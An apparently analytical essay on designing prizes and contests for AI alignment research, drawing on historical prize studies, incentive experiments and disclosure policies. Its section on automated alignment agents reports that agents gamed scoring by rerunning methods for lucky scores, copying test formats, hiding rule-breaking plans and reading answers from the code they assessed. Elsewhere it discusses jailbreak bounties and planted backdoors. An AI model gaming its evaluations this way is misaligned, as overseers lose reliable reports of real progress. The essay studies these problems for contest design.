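| Entries, 1839–1939 | 7% | 12% | 53% |
| Patents, 1856–1872 | under 1% | 8% | 12–16% |
| Renewed patents, 1856–1872 | – | 18% | 23% |

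Medals seem to have mattered more than money, but the estimates for gold medals are uncertain. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied, often alongside larger cash prizes. When the researchers controlled for the cash prizes, the gold medal's effect on entries shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and its effect on renewed patents also became less certain. Over the whole century, they found no significant effect of either money or medals on the number of patents.

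The study then tested for redirection. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation period, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those switched from their first category. But announcing prizes in a category did not make inventors measurably more likely to switch into it. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the Society's contests. Within this group, a gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents, perhaps because inventors learned from the prize where a good machine would sell.

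These tests could have missed some redirection. They followed inventors of agricultural machinery, so they might not have detected someone who designed a plough instead of a loom. Brunt and colleagues also warn that inventors who knew the schedule could have held back a finished machine until its category was eligible. The patent would then have counted as an effect of the prize even though the prize had delayed it. Some inventors may also have patented machines only because exhibiting them made copying easier.

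In their 2011 working paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirection could not explain the rise in innovation. In the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they concluded instead that redirection explains part of it. The study is still good evidence that prizes can produce additional work, but a funder should not count every extra patent in the prize category as a gain.

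The Royal Society of Arts had less success with its prizes. It initially refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the Agricultural Society let entrants have both a patent and a prize. *Prestige and Profit*, which examines several thousand Society of Arts prizes from 1750 to 1850, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions typically chose patents. An alignment contest that required entrants to give up a publication or a paid job might similarly attract only people who had no better use for their work.

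### People who need an incentive to enter

People brought in by a prize may do about as well as those who would have come anyway. In *Can Innovators be Created?*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2018) gave some people an extra incentive to enter an innovation contest. Those who joined only because of the incentive differed from the volunteers in their observable characteristics, but on average they performed about equally well. Sending encouragement to randomly chosen members of both groups did not change this result.

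If that held for alignment, a funder could expand the field by paying people to try it. But the study may have missed a small difference, and Graff Zivin and Lyons qualified the result in a 2020 version of the paper. A contest can also suit beginners better than a research problem that takes a year just to understand.

No organizer of an alignment contest or hackathon appears to have published a study that follows all entrants, including the losers, and compares them with similar people who did not take part. Some individual careers suggest that contests draw people into the field. Jacob Hilton, for example, won a prize for an ELK proposal and later helped announce another ARC contest. However, people who enter alignment contests are already interested in alignment, so many of them would have joined the field anyway.

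An organiser with more applicants than places could choose entrants by lottery and check two years later how many in each group were doing alignment research. If 2% of those who lost the lottery and 4% of those who won it were doing so, the organiser would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An easier option is to ask applicants, before they know the result, what they plan to work on if they don't get in, and then check what the rejected ones did.

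### Payment and curiosity

Money can change how people work as well as how much they do. The economists Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested this in a laboratory game in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants started with a strategy that made a reasonable profit. They could make small improvements to it or try something quite different, such as another location, which might lose money at first but could eventually earn much more.

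One group received a fixed wage, one received a share of the profits from every round, and one received a share of the profits from only the last ten rounds. The third group experimented more and was more likely to find the best strategy. Early failures didn't reduce their pay, but they still had a reason to learn from those failures. People who shared the profits from every round lost income whenever they tried a bad idea.

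A contest with one deadline resembles the arrangement that worked best in the laboratory, because nobody loses prize money for a failed experiment in the first month. A tournament like Apex, which pays the leader every day, is closer to paying for every round. The comparison is imperfect, because the laboratory participants did not have to pay for their own experiments. An entrant without savings might still avoid a risky idea, even with a late deadline.

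Payment can also reduce people's interest in a task, which psychologists call crowding out. In 1999, Edward Deci and colleagues analyzed 128 experiments and found that people who had expected a material reward for doing something interesting tended to spend less time on it afterwards, when they were free to choose. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. Crowding out would matter for alignment if researchers who had worked on a problem out of curiosity lost interest when the prizes stopped.

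Very small payments may work less well than either larger payments or none. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received nothing extra for correct answers got about 28 right on average, those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23, and those offered one shekel got about 35. Students offered three shekels did no better than those offered one. A $20 reward for reporting a model's fault could similarly attract less careful work than a request for unpaid help.

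Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to creative work. In Graff Zivin and Lyons's contest, a single large prize did better on novelty than ten smaller ones, which they note contrasts with Erat and Gneezy's earlier findings on pay and creativity. None of these experiments involved alignment researchers. Kosoy's account is evidence against crowding out in her case, because the prize gave her a reason to publish ideas she already cared about but considered unfinished.

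### Parameter Golf

People can enter a contest by having an AI agent do most of the work, so they need only enough interest to start the agent and pay for its computing time.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents. The task was unrelated to alignment. Entrants had to train a language model to predict unseen text as accurately as possible, in at most ten minutes on eight powerful processors. The model and its training code could take up at most 16 megabytes. Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions.

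Agents made it easier to enter by helping people set up experiments and understand unfamiliar code. But a company also provided $1 million worth of computing, so it is unclear how many people took part because of the agents. OpenAI ran the contest partly to find talented researchers and considered it useful for that, although recruiters now have to work out how much of an entry reflects the person's skill rather than the agent's.

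Many submissions made small changes to leading entries. This spread good ideas quickly but made it harder to tell who deserved credit. One entry that OpenAI, the organiser, singled out for praise combined improvements from two earlier submissions and, OpenAI said, "likely" a third.

Scoring also required careful reading of the code. One entrant let the model keep learning during the test, but only from text it had already been scored on, which the rules allowed. If the model had learned from each passage before predicting it, the score would have been meaningless, and the code for the two methods might differ only in the order of a few lines.

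Some entries that broke the rules got unusually good scores, and other entrants' agents copied and built on them. At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for its staff to inspect them all. It built a bot to flag submissions for human review, and independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard.

Reproducing all 2,000 submissions would have taken about 333 hours on the eight processors, assuming each used its full ten minutes. Reading each one for half an hour would have taken 1,000 hours of staff time. A bot can reduce the staff time, but someone still has to check the entries it flags and a sample of those it passes.

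### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on alignment research. It covered ten kinds of failure, such as sycophancy, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the fault out of a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could see one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

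The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the tests using a geometric mean, so that a method could not do well by improving on only one. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, and a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of about 57%.

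The leading methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a held-out test. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the agents could test and improve their ideas, which they did about 150 times for each failure, and the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also favours the agents. Suppose every method is equally good, but random error moves the scores by a typical five percentage points. The best of 150 will look about 13 points better than it is, compared with about 5 points for the best of four human ideas.

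The agents' lead over humans also depends on which human proposal they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception on average over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But it also reports that Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. For a sponsor who needs one good method, the comparison between the best methods matters more than the averages.

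The researchers also gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems with good automatic tests, a prize for human suggestions may therefore add little to what agents would find alone. However, the people who supplied the ideas lacked the resources of frontier laboratories, and the result does not extend to research that no benchmark can score.

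Agents that enter separately may also propose similar ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents made much less progress without different suggested directions to start from, because they quickly settled on similar ideas. A contest with 100 entrants who all use the same model could therefore give its sponsor far fewer than 100 independent chances of success.

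### The cost of checking

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the processor used to train the model. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6.40 for each of 150 methods. At that cost, entering a method for a $5,000 prize is worthwhile if its chance of winning is better than about one in 780. If 780 such entries arrived and a researcher spent an hour reviewing each, at the $150 an hour Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the sponsor would spend $117,000 on reviewing entries for a $5,000 prize.

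Automatic tests cost much less but can miss harm. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test for this was fairly coarse. On five of the ten failures, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These drops were within the margin of error, so the methods passed. A company that wanted to use one of them would need to run larger tests and test other abilities.

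Success on a small model may not carry over to a large one either. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents also found shortcuts, such as running the code they were supposed to assess and reading off the answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

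In the August study, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others involved training data that copied a test's format, or a disguised plan to do something the rules prohibited. The monitors could read the agents' reasoning, which often revealed what they intended. A contest organiser may receive only the finished entry, and an entrant who hands over the agent's records could leave out the incriminating ones.

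Cheap agents also change what counts as additional work. If an organiser can spend $960 on agents and get a method that scores 60%, a $100,000 prize should not go to someone who used the same agents to reach the same result. The organiser could run agents first, publish their best score and pay only for improvements on it. It could also offer prizes for tests of failures that nobody can yet measure, since agents need a measurable target. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

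The Royal Agricultural Society had trouble checking its entries long before anyone could produce entries automatically. By the mid-1850s it was receiving more machines than it could test, so it began rotating its prizes. Its trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, and Brunt and colleagues identify the expense as a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions. To discourage spurious entries, it charged non-members a fee, which it refunded if the machine was genuinely new, whether or not the machine worked.

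A similar fee, refunded for original entries, could limit automated entries without penalising people who try something original and fail. If each entry to a $5,000 contest required a $150 deposit, submitting one of the $6.40 methods would be worthwhile only if the entrant expected a refund or had more than about a 3% chance of winning. Each deposit that was not refunded would also pay for an hour of checking that entry. But the sponsor would have to pay for checking the original entries, and someone would still have to decide which ones were original.

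## Secrecy, duplicated work and harmful findings

Delaney argues that prizes discourage collaboration and open science. Entrants keep partial results to themselves because publishing them would help their rivals. The field then gains little from the extra research, and rivals spend time producing the same results. Contests could slow progress in interpretability because the field is young and its researchers depend on shared tools and need to know which approaches have failed.

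### What entrants gain by keeping quiet

Suppose two teams are competing for a $100,000 prize and both need the same tool to finish. The team that builds it first has an 80% chance of winning if it keeps the tool to itself, but only 50% if it publishes. Publishing costs that team $30,000 on average. If it keeps the tool secret and its rival spends $20,000 building the same tool, that $20,000 pays for work already done.

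Entrants have less reason for secrecy if they want credit for their ideas or if the rules require publication. The AI Alignment Prize accepted only work that entrants had posted online, where other researchers could criticise it, as Demski did with Turner's work. Entrants have more reason for secrecy when they are searching for a hidden trigger, because a single clue could be enough for a rival to win the prize.

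Researchers outside contests don't share everything as they go, either. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, group academic science with patents and public contests because people in all three usually disclose only finished work. The Human Genome Project was an exception. More than 1,000 scientists agreed to release DNA sequences within 24 hours of finding them, in return for stable funding. Grants can therefore get researchers to share much more than they normally would, but only if the funder makes sharing a condition.

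Some duplicated work is useful. When two entrants in the MIT contest found all four secret trojans with different methods, the organisers learned that both methods worked. But if ten teams repeat the same failed experiment, nobody learns anything new unless the first result was in doubt.

The harm from secrecy also depends on how long it lasts. A contest that runs for a month and then publishes every entry delays other researchers by a few weeks. A grand prize for solving alignment could give people a reason to hide partial results for years.

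### An experiment with open and closed contests

Boudreau and Lakhani used a two-week contest on TopCoder to test the effect of sharing. Harvard Medical School wanted a program to annotate many genetic sequences quickly and accurately, and software scored each submission on both. The researchers divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups with similar skill ratings and offered each group $2,000 in prizes.

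In the closed group, entrants could see one another's scores but not their code. In the open group, everyone could read and reuse each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second. The open group also divided the money differently, with half going to the five best entrants and half to the people whose code those five said they had used.

Three experts then classified every submission by the combination of techniques it used. The table counts each combination as one approach and sets the best score in the experiment at 100.

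| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort, as incentive theory predicts. Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed group, and they submitted about three entries each, compared with seven. They reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14, although only 60% of participants answered that question. But some people in the open group may have submitted fewer entries because they could learn from other people's, or because they did not want to reveal their own.

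The open group nevertheless produced the best program. Thirty of its 33 entrants read other people's code, and they looked at an average of 34 submissions each. Their scores tended to rise together as good ideas spread, while scores in the closed group moved up and down independently.

Duplication was common under both rules. The average entrant tried 1.96 approaches in the closed group and 1.67 in the open one, which works out to about three people per approach in each. But people in the open group could start from the best code so far, while those in the closed group had to write their own.

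The experiment had only one group under each rule, so one exceptional entrant could account for much of the difference between 71 and 100. The open group's top prizes were also half as large, which may explain some of the fall in entry. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better performance under openness is not a general finding. They put more weight on the tradeoff between reuse and effort, and on the tendency of open groups to converge.

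Convergence helped in this contest because the early leaders had chosen good approaches. Every submission in the open group used an approach that ranked in the top half of those in the experiment by the highest score anyone achieved with it. On a harder problem, everyone could follow the early leader into a dead end. Even a public score can have this effect, as it did on EleutherAI's team in the lie-detection contest.

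Innovation Growth Lab concludes that sharing while the work is under way is probably more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that waiting until the end to share may be better when they don't. By that reasoning, a contest to tune a steering direction should be open, and a contest to find a new way of detecting deception should start closed.

### When to hide a rival's success

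An organiser also has to decide whether to announce that someone has succeeded. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study this choice when nobody knows whether a problem is solvable and the sponsor needs only one solution. If the sponsor announces any success at once and gives the winner the whole prize, a team that hears no announcement knows its rivals have failed too, and it may give up on a problem it could have solved.

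In a hypothetical contest, two teams compete for $100,000, and each has time for two attempts costing $20,000 apiece. The problem has an 80% chance of being solvable, and if it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. After both teams fail once, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 50%, so another attempt has a 25% chance of working. Success would be worth $75,000 on average, because the other team might succeed at the same time and take half. The second attempt is therefore worth $18,750, less than it costs, and both teams stop.

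Suppose instead that the organiser hides all results until the end and splits the prize equally among everyone who succeeds. A team that has failed once thinks there is a one in three chance that its rival has succeeded. If the rival has succeeded, the problem must be solvable, and another attempt has a 50% chance of earning $50,000, so it is worth $25,000. If the rival has failed, the attempt is worth $18,750, as before. The weighted average is about $20,800, so the team tries again. The chance that somebody solves the problem rises from 60% to 75%.

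The organiser has to both hide the results and split the prize. If it hides the results but still pays only the first team to succeed, a second attempt is worth just $12,500, because the rival may already have won. If it splits the prize but announces the results, two teams that have both failed are in the same position as at the start, and they stop.

The gain comes with some duplicated work, because a team will sometimes make a second attempt after its rival has already succeeded. In this example, that wastes $8,000 on average. A sponsor that badly wants a solution may think the gain is worth the waste, so duplication alone does not make a contest a bad choice.

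Halac and colleagues extend the result to more teams, and to any contest that never pays a later success more than an earlier one. The sponsor should hide success and share the prize if a team would keep working even after learning that all its rivals had succeeded. If a team would stop after learning that even one had, the sponsor should announce success at once and pay only the winner. Between these cases, the sponsor should stay silent until a certain number of teams have succeeded.

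In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested the two-team version on 56 people, mostly undergraduates. Participants could take $6 or draw a poker chip from a bag, and a green chip was worth $40. There was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips. Contests with hidden results encouraged more attempts than public ones, whether or not the prize was shared, and contests that hid results and shared the prize did best. The advantage held over a wider range of conditions than the theory predicted, though drawing chips requires none of the skill or persistence that research does.

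This work deals with news of success and has little on sharing methods. In the model, a failed attempt only makes the problem look less solvable, whereas a published failure in interpretability can help another team choose a better method. Hiding results also loses its advantage if the teams' approaches differ so much that one team can learn nothing from another's failure.

### Paying entrants to share

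Delaney would pay his intermediate prizes for partial results only if the winners share their findings. In the earlier tool example, the prize would have to exceed $30,000 to make publishing worthwhile for the winner, but publishing would save the rival only $20,000. The prize would therefore be worth its cost only if other researchers also used the tool. A smaller prize should be enough early in a contest, when a partial result gives its owner less of a lead.

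An organiser can also pay participants directly when others reuse their work, as Boudreau and Lakhani did in their open group. The winners reported whose code they had used and how much it had contributed. Their answers did not affect their own pay, so they had no financial reason to leave anyone out, but they also had no reason to be careful. In a contest with more money at stake, winners could falsely credit a friend.

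Delayed release looks promising. The third group, which shared nothing for a week, had nearly as many entrants and approaches as the closed group, and a better winning program. Apex hides most entries for only a day, which gives its entrants far less time to develop different ideas. A research contest might need a closed period of a month or more, followed by an open one in which everyone can combine the best work.

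Some prize-winners in the SaTML chatbot contest became co-authors of its final report. Offering co-authorship costs the sponsor almost nothing and can get failed methods published as well as successful ones. But the report comes too late to stop teams duplicating work during the contest, and co-authorship matters more to academics than to people who want to sell a tool. An organiser can easily combine it with delayed release, and reserve intermediate prizes for tools that every team would otherwise have to build.

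### Findings that are dangerous to publish

These remedies make sense only if other people should see the results. A contest to find faults in a model can also pay for knowledge that helps attackers, and Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas.

Interpretability results can have harmful uses too. Someone who has a direction that makes a model more honest can subtract it to make the model less honest. A tool that shows why a model writes faulty code may help the model's developer build a more capable one, which some people in the field consider dangerous in itself. Sharing the tool only with the sponsor doesn't help with this second problem if the sponsor is an AI company.

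OpenAI requires secrecy in its contests on biological risks. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get a model past its safeguards on all ten test questions about biology and chemistry. People could enter only by application or invitation, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, all findings and all communications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the same rule in April 2026 but had five test questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the contest a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

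The agreement keeps dangerous prompts away from the public, but it can encourage duplicated work. In the 2025 and April 2026 rounds, the full reward went only to the first universal jailbreak. If entrants cannot share their findings, several may spend weeks finding the same jailbreak, and all but the first risk getting little or nothing. OpenAI could reduce this waste by telling participants when someone has won, without revealing the prompt.

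Ordinary security bounties usually follow responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a programme of this kind for faults in OpenAI's software. When the company raised its rewards, it promised to top up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. Such a promise gives finders less reason to hold back a dangerous fault in the hope of a higher reward.

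### Deadlines for publication

Responsible disclosure needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise keep a fault secret indefinitely. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, generally gives developers of publicly available systems no more than 60 days before it publishes a security vulnerability, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated in August 2026). The two sides can agree to extend the deadline if the developer is making a real effort to fix the vulnerability. The policy treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, since an attacker could use them immediately.

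Transluce handles behavioural flaws such as sycophancy and deception case by case. A developer may have no specific fix for a model that flatters its users, so 60 days of secrecy might achieve nothing, while publication could help customers choose a safer product. Most alignment contests target such flaws, so their organisers have less reason for secrecy than the organisers of a bounty on biological risks.

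The policy lets Transluce withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially if nobody can repair the system. This matters for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Transluce may also withhold some prompts that expose a fault, to test later whether the developer has fixed the fault in general or only blocked the published examples. A contest organiser could use withheld entries for the same kind of test.

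Keeping software faults secret is also becoming less effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for faults that its models find in other organisations' software, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other models are increasingly likely to find the same faults. The same may be true of faults in AI models, but retraining a model can take longer than patching a program, so a contest organiser should not simply copy the 30-day deadline.

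### Keeping the benefits of an open contest

A closed contest can still give its sponsor many independent attempts. If 20 vetted entrants each have a 10% chance of finding a fault, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. An open contest with 200 entrants who each have a 2% chance would raise this to 98%, but it would also show many more people how to look for faults. That small gain may not justify the risk. The case for open entry is stronger if the sponsor does not know what expertise the problem needs, because vetting by experience will tend to exclude the outsiders who might solve it.

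Entrants can also learn from one another without making their work public. After a closed first stage, a sponsor could let vetted teams under a shared agreement read each other's entries. This should preserve much of the benefit that Boudreau and Lakhani found in reuse, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

Secrecy makes publicity and outside checking harder to keep. An entrant who cannot describe a discovery gains little reputation from it, so the sponsor may have to pay more. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the sponsor rejected a valid finding or left a fault unrepaired. Transluce admits that its own non-disclosure agreements with developers may prevent it from following its policy. A sponsor could let an independent reviewer see every entry and publish how many faults entrants found, how serious they were and how many remain. The agreement with entrants could also set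 a date after which they may publish, except for details that would still be dangerous.

Some contests can avoid the problem by using a model built for the contest. Nobody outside the contest relies on a model with a planted backdoor, so publishing its trigger endangers no users. The search method might still help an attacker find faults in real products, so the organiser should consider that risk before releasing the code. But a sponsor looking for people who are good at finding dangerous behaviour can often test entrants openly on a harmless planted fault, then invite the best to examine the real model in private.
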